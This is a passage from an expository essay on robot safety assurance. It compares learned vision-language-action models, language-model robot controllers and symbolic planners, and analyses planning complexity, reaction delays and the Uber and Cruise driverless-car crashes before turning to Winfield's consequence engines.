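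Robotics seemed likely to be an exception to this lesson, because developers can't download years of experience with door handles as they download text for language models. In Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it*, a roboticist explains that he had expected tasks such as inserting a key or spreading peanut butter to require force sensors, but the company Physical Intelligence managed them with cameras alone. In the method he describes, people guide the robot through the task by remote control hundreds of times, and a model learns from the recordings.

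### From camera images to motor commands

Many of these learned policies are vision-language-action (VLA) models. One is Gemini Robotics, which Google introduced in 2025. Google's *Gemini Robotics を発表、AI を物理世界へ* described it as a version of Gemini 2.0 with physical action added as a new type of output. According to Google DeepMind (2026), a later version can take an instruction to put a watering can in a green bin and control a humanoid's whole body as it walks to the table and picks up the can.

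*NS-VLA* (2026) sets out formally what such a model computes. At each decision t it takes an instruction x and an observation oₜ, which consists of camera images Iₜ and the robot's sense of its own posture Sₜ. It returns a "chunk" of H commands to carry out in order:

Aₜ = π_θ(x, oₜ), where oₜ = (Iₜ, Sₜ) and Aₜ = (aₜ, aₜ₊₁, …, aₜ₊H₋₁).

The symbol θ stands for the network's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If the delivery robot ran on a VLA model, the network would cut each camera image into patches and convert every patch, and every word of "take the parcel to the far door", into a list of numbers. Its layers would then combine these lists, so that the word "door" affects how strongly the patches showing the door influence the result. A final stage would turn that result into wheel speeds. Some models divide the range of each command into a few hundred steps and treat each step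 like a word. Others start from random numbers and correct them repeatedly until they form a smooth movement.

Developers usually take a model trained on text and images and train it further to imitate demonstrations. Some then add reinforcement learning. *PRICE the Action Chunks* (2026) reports that adding reinforcement learning raised a VLA model's success rate on six simulated tasks from 31.9% to 90.0%.

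Chunks give a slow network time to compute its next output, but they keep the robot acting on an old image. Suppose each chunk lasts one second and the network needs 0.3 seconds to produce the next one, while the delivery robot keeps moving at 1 m/s. If somebody steps out two metres ahead just after the camera has taken an image, the robot will cover 1.3 metres before it can react. If the robot takes a new image every 0.2 seconds and discards the rest of the old chunk, it will cover only half a metre.

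### A slow model and a fast one

Large networks tend to reason better but respond more slowly, so many humanoid robots pair a large network with a smaller, faster one. SiliconANGLE's *Google DeepMind debuts Gemini Robotics 2 model series for humanoid robots* (2026) describes how an "embodied reasoning" model plans the task and sends the plan to a VLA model, which turns it into low-level commands. In Helix, which the robot maker Figure introduced in 2025, the slow model runs seven to nine times a second and the fast one 200 times a second.

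The idea goes back to SayCan, which Google researchers released in 2022. SayCan's language model broke a request to clean up a spill into steps such as getting a rag and going to the spill, according to Understanding Robots' *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics*. The idea also resembles Gat's three-layer design, in which a deliberator planned while a controller kept the robot moving. Innovation Post's *Ecco Gemini Robotics 2* reports that Google's reasoning model, Gemini Robotics ER 2, likewise works out the next step while the robot carries out the current one. The bottom layer differs in that Gat required the controller to be short code with a bounded running time, which an engineer could read, whereas a VLA model may run just as regularly but nobody can read it that way.

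The slow model also has to detect when a step is complete. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* reports a test of identifying the right moment in a task, such as when to stop pouring coffee. The model was accurate 91.3% of the time, and its average error was 0.96 seconds. A delivery robot moving at 1 m/s that stopped that late would overshoot by almost a metre, so the fast model has to handle anything urgent by itself.

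The delay also depends on where the model runs. UA.News' *Google DeepMind unveils Gemini Robotics 2.5 for robots* reports that Gemini Robotics 2.5, the newest version, runs on cloud servers, which adds a delay to each command. Innovation Post describes a lighter model from the previous series that runs on the robot without a network. A safety-critical machine would need a model like this, or a safe way to stop when the connection drops.

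### Theorems and plans

The most impressive evidence that learned models can reason comes from mathematics. In *The Mathocalypse* (October 2026), the complexity theorist Scott Aaronson described an AI proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which OpenAI released with a formal version for the proof checker Lean. The result implies that for many optimisation problems, even a slight improvement on the standard approximations is NP-hard. The following month, in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved!*, he reported that AI had proved a conjecture he had helped formulate about the limits of quantum computing. That proof also has a certificate from Lean, and human experts have worked through and understood it.

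Lean is a symbolic system in which a small core program checks every step of a formal proof against fixed rules of logic, regardless of how the AI found it. These results therefore show that learned models can discover proofs that people had failed to find for years, but the assurance comes partly from explicit inference. The combination works because mathematicians can state a theorem exactly. Nobody can give Lean an equally exact statement that a robot will not hit anyone, since its truth depends on where the people are, which the robot has to find out through its sensors. A robot also cannot discard failed attempts as freely as a mathematician can, because a failed attempt may be an accident.

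Planning is closer to what a robot needs. A classical planner is a symbolic program that takes a formal description of the starting state, the goal and the available actions, usually in a language called PDDL, and searches for a sequence of actions that reaches the goal. In *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp compared one such planner, LAMA, with several language models. On standard problems, OpenAI's GPT-5 was competitive with LAMA. Classical planners don't use the meanings of names, but the language models solved fewer problems when the researchers replaced the names of objects and actions with meaningless ones, which suggests that the models had relied partly on what the words meant.

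GPT-5 is now well behind the best models, so its score is weak evidence of what they can do. A more lasting difference between planners and language models is that if a sound planner's description of the world is right, every plan it returns will achieve the goal. A language model's plan needs a separate check, though a simple program can do this quickly.

*Neurosymbolic Embodied Agents* (2026) combines a vision-language model with a symbolic planner, using each for what it does best. The model searches its surroundings for the few facts the task depends on and writes them as a PDDL problem, which the planner solves. This combination completed between 94.5% and 99.5% of household tasks in one simulator and between 90.3% and 97.8% in another, far more than models that acted directly on what they saw. A small model with a planner was more reliable than a much larger one without, which counts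 against the view that scale will make symbols unnecessary. However, the simulators offer a fixed set of actions, which suits a planner much better than less structured tasks such as handling a heap of laundry.

### What the robots controlled, and how fast

Two results from November 2026 show how far learned models have come in acting. Parada (2026), in *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, introduced Google DeepMind's most capable VLA model, which the company and its partners tried on a humanoid robot in Mercedes-Benz factories. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) put language models in charge of a simulated humanoid. In the same month Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026) reviewed results from many benchmarks, including one on real robots. The tests gave the models quite different jobs:

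| Test | What the learned model did | Success | Speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo 2 humanoid, two car plants | moved arms and hands while a second model followed the workflow | 96% | no published time per part in the press accounts |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, simulated Unitree G1 humanoid | wrote code to direct the robot, with a separate controller for balance | 61 of 100 episodes | robot moved for a small fraction of each session |
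| Leading language model, hardest tasks on real robots | controlled the robot as a coding agent | about 1 in 10 | about 30 minutes and $115 per completed task |

The factory job was kitting. The robot took metal brackets from bins of loose parts and put them into trays in the order each vehicle required, according to Infobae's *Google prueba robot humanoide en fábricas de Mercedes-Benz y publica una prueba* (2026). It worked on active production lines in Hungary and Germany. Infobae's *Robots de Google hacen más de 200 tareas* (2026) reports that it could correct deviations without human help. The same model can also tie a bow and use a pipette. Epoch AI notes that the large majority of industrial robots in service follow scripts or remote control.

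A 96% success rate means one failure in 25. The accounts do not specify whether the figure applies to single brackets, but if it does, a tray of ten would be completely right only 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66). According to UA.News, DeepMind's Kanishka Rao expects the last 4% to be difficult, and Parada said developers have to choose between the highest accuracy in particular settings and a wide range of skills.

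The 96% is also a measure of liveness. The arm could pass too close to a worker's head and still put the bracket in the right slot, while a misplaced bracket might hurt nobody. DeepMind's safety figures come from other tests. Infobae reports that a method for steering the model's reasoning around hazards increased safe task completion by 33% near obstacles and 43% near people. Without the starting rates, these figures don't show how much danger remains. A 43% increase from 60%, for example, would leave about one task in seven unsafe or unfinished.

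In the simulated test, each language model had five practice episodes per task, kept only the notes and code it had written, then faced ten new scenes with different rooms and lighting. The winner, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, was perfect at playing a melody on a toy piano, adding on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. All nine models walked to their goal in every navigation episode without moving a package. None put any laundry in the washing machine, and together they put five dishes in the dishwasher rack in 90 attempts.

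A separate experiment in Laurente-Ticong's *OpenAI Leads a Humanoid Robot Benchmark* matters more for safety. The nine models were told in plain English that the dish they were handling was fragile, but seven of them, including Astra, broke it at least once. Fox wanted systems that represent hazards explicitly. These models had that information but could not all reliably use it to grip the dish gently enough.

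How well a language model controls a robot depends heavily on how engineers connect the two. Anthropic found in July 2026 that language models mostly failed when they had to drive a robot's joints themselves, but could complete real tasks when they supervised a pretrained controller. *Modern LLMs as robot control policies* (Toropov, 2026) reports a different result with a two-armed robot. An earlier Astra model that controlled movement from camera images succeeded 90% of the time on a difficult object-selection test, against 30% for conventional control software. When the model could only choose ready-made movements from written descriptions, it succeeded 25% of the time on an easier test. A supervising model seems to need a controller that can do more than replay fixed motions.

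Speed also depends on the connection between the model and the robot. Laurente-Ticong describes a trial in which Astra used robot arms to stand three bottles upright. When the evaluation group Robocurve let Astra adjust movement speeds and send several commands at once, successes rose from 5 out of 10 to 10 out of 10, and the median time fell from 16.6 minutes to 4, with no change to the model.

Four minutes is acceptable for a task involving three bottles, but far too long when a child runs into the road. Zeyu Shen, a doctoral student at Princeton, told Understanding Robots that Astra was too slow, not reactive enough to sudden changes, and too large to run on board a robot. Chong Zhang of ETH Zurich thought it "totally possible" for one large model to both reason and act well. *Robot-Use Agents*, an essay from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expects that the delays can be overcome,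 but warns that this kind of control may be less reliable than established robotic systems, which matters most in safety-critical uses.

Language models have also been better at reasoning than at physical tasks. 华尔街见闻's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that in the RoboColiseum simulator, four language models beat specialised robot policies at following instructions and understanding space, but all four lost to a specialised policy at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* reports the same pattern in another benchmark, where Astra could arrange number tiles to make the largest number but struggled with precise manipulation. Astra ranked first in that benchmark, but its ranking depended on the mix of tasks.

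This gap may not last. Playground, which sells robot evaluations, reports that on precision tasks the leading policy's odds of outscoring a fixed rival rose 21-fold in three months, after a year without measurable progress. It calculates that if the pace since September continued for another year, the best model would finish about nine in ten of the hardest real-robot tasks, in about three minutes each. Three months of data are too little to forecast the next twelve with much confidence, but they are a good reason not to treat clumsiness as permanent. For now, the evidence favours a pair of models over a single one.

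### The Tower of Hanoi

*The Price Is Not Right* (2026) tests learned control on the Tower of Hanoi puzzle, a task that should favour symbolic methods. The player moves a stack of blocks from one place to another, one block at a time, and may never put a larger block on a smaller one. The paper compares versions of π0, a VLA model from Physical Intelligence, with a neuro-symbolic system that combines a PDDL planner with learned low-level movements. In simulation with three blocks, the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 95% of the time and the best VLA model 34%. Neither system was trained on four blocks, where the neuro-symbolic system succeeded 78% of the time and the VLA models never did. Fine-tuning the VLA models also took nearly a hundred times as much energy as training the neuro-symbolic system.

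Accumulated slips alone would not fully explain why the VLA models never succeeded with four blocks. The shortest solution takes 7 moves with three blocks and 15 with four. If the moves are independent, a robot that completes 7 moves 34% of the time gets each move right about 86% of the time and should complete 15 moves in about one attempt in ten. The VLA models had probably learned sequences for three blocks without learning the rule that generates them. The planner has the rule, so a fourth block only makes its search longer.

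*NS-VLA* reports a similar advantage for a design that splits the policy in two:

π(uₜ, Aₜ | history) = π_high(uₜ | history) × π_low(Aₜ | uₜ, history).

The symbolic upper part selects the next step, such as "open the drawer", and the neural lower part produces the movements for it. After the first step of the long tasks in LIBERO, a set of simulated manipulation problems, this system completed 57.9%, compared with 40.9% for general-purpose vision-language-action (VLA) models and 25.0% for those that learned only by imitation.

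Yet *PRICE the Action Chunks* reached 97.6% on LIBERO's long tasks with a VLA model and no symbolic planner. The two papers' percentages do not measure quite the same thing, but the second shows that a learned policy with enough of the right training can complete long tasks. Symbols help most when the task follows a rule and the robot meets a case outside its training, which is also the kind of case that most worries safety engineers. But the planner can help only with cases its vocabulary covers. That vocabulary can be listed for the Tower of Hanoi, which has blocks, places and a single ordering by size, but there is no such list for a crowded hospital corridor.

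### Symbolic, behaviour-based or neither?

A VLA model looks rather like Brooks's ideal. It turns sensor input into motor commands without a hand-built map or a separate planner, and it runs continually. A language model looks more like Newell and Simon's ideal, since it produces expressions that stand for objects and for actions a robot can carry out. By the broad definition that Vera and Simon applied to Brooks's own robots, both kinds of model are symbol systems.

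"Language is not related to the hard problems of robotics in any way," Brooks said in an article excerpted in *Can bolting LLMs onto robots improve the robots' performance?*. The RoboColiseum results partly support this view, because the models that understood instructions best were poor at manipulation. They also count against a purely reactive design. When the testers removed the record of earlier actions, the system put a block in a box in only two of four layouts, down from all four. In both failures the robot picked up the block and then kept trying the same movement. It needed memory for much the same reason that the delivery robot needs to remember it has already called for somebody to open the door.

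The labels matter less than the advantages Harper saw in the two traditions, which were reasoning that an assessor could trace and task modules that engineers could examine one at a time. A single trained network has neither advantage, so for assurance it belongs to neither tradition. It contains no rules to read, and no log of priority switches can show which module controlled the wheels. Its reasoning model may write a plan in plain English, but the plan is another output of the network and may leave out whatever led the network to choose it. MYCIN's record, by contrast, listed the rules that had produced its conclusion.

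Language models that control robots by writing code are a partial exception. Engineers could keep a program that Astra wrote for loading a shelf, review and test it, and run it without the model. The program would then be ordinary symbolic software, and who wrote it would matter no more than who found a proof that Lean has checked. This works only if the program does not call a neural network to recognise what is on the shelf.

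### Ladkin's objection

Ladkin, who told Frith in 2000 that nobody could verify a system's "intelligence", argued in 2024 that standard verification suits symbolic software but not trained networks. Engineers write down what symbolic software must do, divide the requirement among its parts and check each part. If the delivery robot must halt for anything within 0.8 metres, a reviewer can find the line of code that compares the distance with 0.8 and test values above and below 0.8. A network that has learned to halt for people may contain billions of weights, and a reviewer cannot identify the ones that represent a person or 0.8 metres. Engineers can verify the program that trains the network, because it is symbolic software, but this only tells them that training ran correctly, not whether the robot will halt.

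This objection concerns evidence and does not show that trained networks are dangerous. Standards bodies have begun to look for other ways to assure safety, as in the technical report ISO/IEC TR 5469, which a later section covers.

Defenders of learned models reply that a system can be judged by its behaviour. Examiners license human drivers without inspecting their brains, and regulators approve drugs on trial results even when nobody fully understands how the drugs work. Makers of driverless cars now argue from their safety records in the same way. This is a strong argument, because a record covers the whole machine in its actual surroundings, including hazards that nobody thought to specify. Verification cannot provide that coverage, and Harper himself insisted that formal methods do not show whether the specified behaviour is right.

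But a record applies only to one version of a system in one setting, and for most robots it is short. As with Tooth's faultless trials, even 100 successes in a row would be compatible with a true failure rate of 3%. Playground found that nine of the ten highest-ranked robot policies in November 2026 were less than three months old. A developer who wants to rely on a record has to keep one of these models in service unchanged for years while better ones appear, and so gives up much of the improvement that Sutton's argument implies.

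## Can a machine act in time through a model of the world?

Many driverless cars keep a model of the world, predict how it will change and plan a path through it at speed, an approach Harper advised against for machinery. Harper expected such machines to act too late when their surroundings changed quickly. His evidence came from mobile robots of the 1960s and 1970s, which coped with plain rooms and simple blocks but almost completely failed outdoors. According to Harper, some stood still while they repeatedly revised their models and plans, and others kept following outdated plans and ran into obstacles.

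A robot that never sets off and a robot that hits a chair somebody has moved fail for different reasons. The first has a planner too slow for its surroundings, while the second may have an excellent planner that is working from the chair's old position. Faster computers fix the first problem but do little for the second, because the planner would still be using the wrong position. Critics of world models often do not separate the argument about slow planning from the argument about outdated information.

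### What half a second costs

A car at 100 km/h covers 27.8 metres a second. If it takes half a second to re-plan, it travels 13.9 metres before the new plan can affect the wheels, and hard braking at 7 m/s² then takes another 55 metres. The same delay matters far less to a slow machine:

| Delay | Delivery robot, 1 m/s | Car, 50 km/h | Car, 100 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 0.05 m | 0.7 m | 1.4 m |
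| 0.5 s | 0.5 m | 6.9 m | 13.9 m |
| 3 s | 3 m | 41.7 m | 83.3 m |

The robots that stood still suffered from a further effect. Suppose a planner has to start again whenever something relevant moves, and such changes arrive at random, λ times a second on average. If each plan takes T seconds of uninterrupted work, the average wait for a finished plan is

W = (e^(λT) − 1) / λ.

If the world changes at random, once a second on average, and the planner must start again after each change, a planner that needs 3 seconds takes 19 seconds on average to finish, while one that needs 0.1 seconds takes 0.105. Making the planner 30 times faster therefore cuts the average wait by a factor of about 180, so the early robots had more to gain from better hardware than the increase in computing speed alone would suggest.

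### Is planning intractable?

Harper also argued on theoretical grounds that it is NP-complete to determine whether a robot can generate a plan in finite time when its inputs change arbitrarily. A computer can quickly check a proposed solution to an NP-complete problem, but no known method finds one quickly in every case. Harper wrote that the planning problem becomes bounded only under assumptions about factors such as processor performance.

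The standard results come from *The Computational Complexity of Propositional STRIPS Planning* (Bylander, 1994), which analysed a simple form of STRIPS, the planning language that SRI developed for Shakey. A problem consists of a list of conditions that can be true or false, a starting state, some goals and a set of actions. Each action has preconditions, which must hold for it to have any effect, and postconditions, which it makes true or false. For a delivery robot, the conditions might include "parcel on board" and "door open".

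Bylander proved that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete. It is therefore among the hardest problems that a computer can solve using memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. Computer scientists assume that such problems are harder than NP-complete ones. The difficulty comes partly from the length of plans. With n conditions there are 2ⁿ possible states, and even the shortest plan may have to pass through a large share of them.

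Restricting what actions can do makes planning easier. If actions can make conditions true but never false, no plan needs more steps than there are conditions, and the problem becomes NP-complete. If every action changes just one condition and requires only that certain others be true, an algorithm can always solve the problem in polynomial time. A slightly modified version of stacking blocks, the classic task of early robots, meets this second restriction.

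Harper's statement is therefore wrong in its details. NP-completeness applies to a restricted kind of planning, and Bylander's problems have no changing inputs. The starting state is fully known, and every action has a predictable result. A computer could also, in principle, solve each problem in finite time by examining all 2ⁿ states. But Harper was right that planning is hard in general, even when the world changes only through the planner's own actions.

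Bylander's results do not favour behaviour-based control, because, as he noted, they hold however the planner works, and he included reactive planners. Any controller guaranteed to reach the goal whenever it can be reached faces the same difficulty. A behaviour-based robot avoids the difficulty by giving up that guarantee, and with it some liveness, as the two-module delivery robot does when it waits all afternoon in front of somebody.

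Worst-case results also cover every problem expressible in the language, but a particular machine meets only some of them. Suppose a planner can examine 10 million states a second. With 20 conditions there are about a million states, and an exhaustive search takes a tenth of a second. With 40 conditions it takes about 30 hours. A computer a thousand times faster could handle only ten more conditions in the same time, so faster hardware alone cannot make exhaustive search practical when there are many conditions.

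Few robots need to solve planning problems in their most general form. A delivery robot, for example, can find its route across a building by searching a map. If the map has 10,000 squares, a standard algorithm needs to process each about once. Safety-critical machines can also usually accept any safe plan, even if it isn't the best one, which can make planning easier. Bylander cites results showing that finding the shortest plan for stacking blocks is NP-hard, although finding some plan is easy.

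Bylander suggested studying average running times and special-purpose planners, and he reported that most problems are easy under certain assumptions about which ones arise. An average is not enough for certification, which requires either a limit on planning time for every problem the machine can meet or a safe action for it to take when the planner exceeds its time limit.

### From a Pentium III to city streets

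Harper accepted that the early robots had very slow computers and that a robot with a Pentium III, a fast processor in 2000, would do much better. But he thought the applications had also become harder, and that a car travelling at 100 km/h might need more computing power than even a 4 GHz processor could provide.

*Functional Safety and Oracular Subsystems* (Ladkin, 2024) recounts the races for automated vehicles held by DARPA, the US defence research agency. No vehicle finished the off-road race in 2004. Five finished a 212-kilometre course in 2005, and in 2007 six completed 96 kilometres in a mock city where the other competitors served as moving obstacles. Stanley, the winner in 2005, used laser scans to map the ground ahead and planned its path from that map. World models had become fast enough for driving in traffic, although these courses excluded the public.

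Later cars updated their models many times a second. The log of an Uber test car from 2018 shows that it sometimes reclassified an object after as little as a tenth of a second, in which time the car travelled about two metres. For ordinary driving, faster hardware has largely answered the argument that planning is too slow. The recorded failures of driving systems therefore matter more for the argument about what their models contained.

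### The shadow on the highway

Harper's modern example was the automated-highway car that swerved at a shadow with Leveson on board. He guessed that its world model had been too slow. He compared the car with early robots that misclassified objects in the morning and late afternoon, when shadows were long, so that objects seemed to appear and disappear.

The incident is weak evidence for that diagnosis. A behaviour module that steers by the painted line, without a model, would also swerve if it mistook the edge of a shadow for the line. Memory might even have helped, since the road had been straight a moment earlier and the software could have rejected one odd image. When Leveson's party asked about tunnels and bridges, the safety driver said the team had not tackled that problem yet. This suggests a general difficulty with recognising shadows, which a faster computer would not have removed.

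### The pedestrian without a history

The Uber crash is much better documented. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo with Uber's experimental driving system struck and killed a 49-year-old woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated, and its *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) sets out what the software recorded.

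The car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was roughly 110 metres from the point where it hit her. At 44 mph (about 20 m/s), braking to a stop at 7 m/s² takes 28 metres, and half a second of re-planning would have added 10 metres, so the car had almost three times the distance it needed.

The software predicted an object's path from its class and its tracking history, the list of places where the sensors had detected it. It assumed that a vehicle would follow its lane and an object of class "other" would stay where it was. Whenever an object's class changed, the software stopped using that object's tracking history.

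| Seconds before impact | Class | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | vehicle | not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | other | stationary |
| 4.2 | vehicle | stationary |
| 3.9 | vehicle | along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | switches between vehicle and other | switches between the two |
| 2.6 | bicycle | stationary |
| 2.5 | bicycle | along the next lane |
| 1.5 | other | stationary, partly in the car's lane |
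| 1.2 | bicycle | in the car's lane, collision imminent |

The software never classified her as a pedestrian, and its design made no allowance for people who cross away from a crosswalk. But it did not need the right class to predict danger. Two positions a short time apart give a speed and a direction, and anything moving steadily sideways towards the car's lane will probably enter it. Uber's software had measured these positions but discarded them each time it changed her class, even though they were still good. This is nearly the opposite of Harper's second failure, in which robots kept old information for too long.

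A delay did contribute to the crash. When the software predicted a collision, 1.2 seconds before impact, a rule held back braking for one second, during which the car travelled almost 19 metres. Uber told the investigators that it had added this pause because false alarms might otherwise make the car brake or swerve violently. A faster processor would not have shortened the pause, but more reliable predictions would have made it less necessary.

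Even at that point, hard braking could have made a large difference. Tempe police estimated that the Volvo could slow at an average of 0.92 g (about 9 m/s²) on that road. At that rate it would have stopped in about 21 metres, just short of the point of impact about 22 metres away, although real brakes take a moment to reach full force. Uber's software limited automatic braking to 0.71 g. If braking at that limit could not prevent a collision, the software sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually instead of braking hard to reduce the force of the impact.

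The NTSB found that the probable cause was that the human operator failed to monitor the road because she was distracted by her phone. It listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment among the contributing factors. Uber had also switched off Volvo's emergency braking, which could have acted as a runtime guard.

After the crash, Uber gave the model more memory by making the software keep an object's history when its class changed. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2019), Uber told investigators that the revised system would have identified the woman correctly and started controlled braking more than four seconds before impact. This is the company's own estimate, and Uber had also changed other parts of the software.

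### Pulling over with somebody under the car

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver in a Nissan struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. Cruise hired the engineering firm Exponent to investigate. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) reconstructs the sequence of events from Exponent's report and bears on both arguments.

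The pedestrian entered the Cruise car's lane 6.6 metres ahead of it, 0.78 seconds before it hit her. Exponent found that braking at that moment would have avoided the collision. If the car could brake at 0.9 g, it needed 3.8 metres to stop from 18.4 mph, so the brakes had to take full effect within about a third of a second. The car sent its braking and steering commands 0.53 seconds after she entered the lane, so a fraction of a second mattered, as the argument from speed predicts.

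The software's collision checker took most of that time, 0.37 seconds, to predict an impact, and the commands followed 0.16 seconds later. The software had already lost continuous track of the pedestrian and was detecting them only intermittently. The car braked because something occupied the space ahead, which it was no longer reliably tracking as a person.

The software had also missed an earlier warning. Almost five seconds before the impact, its predicted paths for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision between them. But it did not check for collisions between other road users, so these predictions did not make it slow down.

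The car's next action was a clearer case of acting on a wrong model. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) explains that after a collision, the software chose between staying still and pulling over out of traffic, partly based on where the impact had occurred. According to a passage from Exponent's report quoted in The Autopian, only the pedestrian's raised leg was in view of the relevant laser sensors just before contact. The software placed her beside the car, when she was in front of it, and recorded a side impact. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* reports that the software also failed to identify that the car was already in the lane next to the kerb.

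The Cruise car ran over the pedestrian and stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact. A twentieth of a second later, it started to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. The quick decision did harm because Cruise's remote staff connected to the car only when it was already pulling over. A slower machine would have given them time to assess the situation and intervene.

The manoeuvre is also evidence against simple reflexes. The rule "after a side impact, pull over" links a condition to an action, much as a behaviour module does, so a behaviour-based car with the same rule and the same faulty reading would have pulled over too. The fault was treating one classification as settled even though a side camera showed the pedestrian's feet and lower legs throughout.

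The way the dragging ended gives some support to Brooks's approach. One wheel spun against the pedestrian's body, and the software responded to this abnormal motion by slowing the car to a stop, although it did not identify the cause. Without this response, the car might have dragged her for up to 100 feet. A direct measurement from the wheels limited the harm from an error in the world model.

Cruise changed the software so that a car in the same situation would stay where it was. The company estimated that a collision of this kind with a risk of serious injury could recur once every 10 million to 100 million miles. At that rate, a fleet driving a million miles a week would have one every ten weeks to two years.

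### How long should a record last?

Both cars detected a pedestrian but then failed to keep a usable record of her. The sonar robot in Gat's account has a simpler form of the same fault when it loses the echo from a nearby wall. If it steers by its distance from the wall, the missing echo makes it turn further towards the wall, which makes an echo even less likely. It eventually hits the wall unless another part of the program stops it.

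Alfred avoided this by rejecting sudden long readings and relying on its memory of the wall. But an open doorway also produces a sudden long reading, so Alfred could keep steering by a wall that had ended. It limited how far it could go wrong by travelling no more than two metres without a good reading.

A designer can apply the same idea to moving objects by letting a record become less precise as it ages. If the sensors last placed a person within r₀ metres of some point, and people walk at up to v metres a second, then t seconds later the person is within

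r(t) = r₀ + vt

of that point. For a wall, v is zero and the record stays good until somebody rebuilds the corridor. For a person walking at 1.4 m/s, the radius grows by 14 centimetres in a tenth of a second and by 14 metres in ten seconds.

Suppose a person disappears behind a pillar four metres ahead of the delivery robot, which is travelling at 1 m/s. A robot with no memory continues at full speed. A robot that applies the formula, with r₀ close to zero, calculates that the person could be within half a metre of it after about 1.5 seconds, and it slows down before then. If the person has sat down behind the pillar, the robot loses some time unnecessarily. After ten seconds the person could be anywhere in most of the corridor, so the record is useful only as a warning that somebody is nearby.

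Even a conventional controller needs some memory. In Ladkin's description of feedback control, sensor data update a model of the vehicle and its surroundings, which the controller acts on. The controller calculates speeds and accelerations from positions measured over a short period. The designer must therefore decide how much to store and for how long, rather than whether to have a model.

### Why Winfield wanted robots to simulate

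Alan Winfield, who worked with Harper on a method for proving behaviour-based robots safe, later advocated internal models. In *Robots with Internal Models*, Winfield (2014) noted that the models control engineers already used describe the machine itself and treat its surroundings only as disturbances. He proposed instead that a robot contain a simulation of both itself and its surroundings, and argued that safe and ethical autonomous robots might be impossible without some such form of self-awareness.

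His reason was that designers cannot foresee every situation. In Robohub's *On internal models, consequence engines and Popperian creatures*, he wrote that this kind of model could make robots safe in unknown or unpredictable environments. A behaviour module responds to a condition somebody wrote in advance, whereas a simulation can reveal a danger in a combination of events nobody listed, provided it represents the things involved.

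Winfield called the mechanism a consequence engine. *Towards Verifiably Ethical Robot Behaviour* (2015) describes how it intercepts the robot's ordinary choice of action. The cycle has four steps:

1. The robot sets up its internal simulation to match what its sensors report.
2. It simulates each action it could take next, along with the movements of others nearby.
3. It scores the outcome of each action for itself and for the others.
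4. A safety and ethics layer selects an action from the scores, and the cycle starts again.

One scenario has a person walking towards a hole. Suppose the robot scores a fall into the hole as 10, a bump as 4 and no harm as 0:

| Robot's action | Harm to robot | Harm to person |
|---|---|---|
| Stand still | 0 | 10 |
| Turn away | 0 | 10 |
| Drive into the hole | 10 | 10 |
| Cross the person's path | 4 | 4 |

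A robot that only avoids obstacles will stay where it is, since nothing threatens it, but one that compares the outcomes of staying and moving, and gives priority to the person's safety, will drive across the person's path even though this causes a minor collision.

The first experiments used small wheeled robots called e-pucks, some of which stood in for people. Each action's score was a weighted sum of progress towards the goal, danger to the robot, danger to the "humans" and closeness to them. Such a sum needs careful weights, because otherwise enough progress towards the goal can outweigh a danger. A rule that compares harm to people first and considers progress only to break ties avoids this problem.

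Winfield, Blum and Liu (2014) showed that the robot would sometimes put itself at risk to keep a second robot from harm. It did less well when two "humans" headed for danger at once, saving neither in 14 of 33 trials because it kept switching between them until it was too late. Harper's first failure had recurred even though the robot's computing was fast enough. Each new simulation could reverse the previous choice, and the robot had no rule for sticking to a decision. One remedy is to let it change course only when the alternative is clearly better, much as a latched guard keeps control until a stated condition holds.

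Blum, Winfield and Hafner (2018), in *Simulation-based internal models for safer robots*, tested speed and safety in crowds by comparing a robot that simulated itself and the moving actors around it with a purely reactive one. They described the work as a proof of concept. *Experiments in Artificial Culture* (2021), a later overview of the group's research, describes it as a demonstration of enhanced safety. Winfield, in *Simulation-Based Internal Models for Safer Robots*, acknowledged that predicting the future takes extra computation. The result supports internal models over pure reaction, but it comes from the method's developers and from small robots, which are much easier to predict than people.

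The extra computation depends on how many futures the robot considers. Suppose the delivery robot has eight possible actions and simulates each for three seconds in steps of a tenth of a second. That makes 240 steps, which take about 0.05 seconds at 0.2 milliseconds each. If five people are nearby and each might do any of three things, there are 3⁵, or 243, combinations to simulate for each action, and the same cycle takes almost 12 seconds. To meet its deadline, the robot has to leave out some possibilities, which may include the one that happens.

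Recent work does some of this computation before the decision. *Probabilistic Physics Digital Twin for Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) uses a physics simulation to estimate, for example, how much an object will move after a robot releases it at a given spot. It runs the simulation many times with different physical properties, averages the results, and repeats this for other spots. It then estimates the values between those spots to produce a continuous map, which the robot can search for a nearby spot where the object is expected to move less.

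Looking up a value is much faster than running new simulations, but the map becomes out of date if somebody moves the table. Averages can also hide rare disasters. If one spot always scores 2 for harm, and another scores 50 in one run out of 100 and 1 in the rest, the second has the lower average (1.49) but can do far more harm. A safety engineer would also want a limit on the worst result.

In the Cruise crash, an engine that simulated all the road users together could have predicted the Nissan's collision with the pedestrian almost two seconds before it happened, since the car already had both paths. But an engine that started from the same faulty record could not have prevented the dragging. It would have simulated pulling over with nobody in the way and approved the manoeuvre.

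### Which tasks leave room for a model

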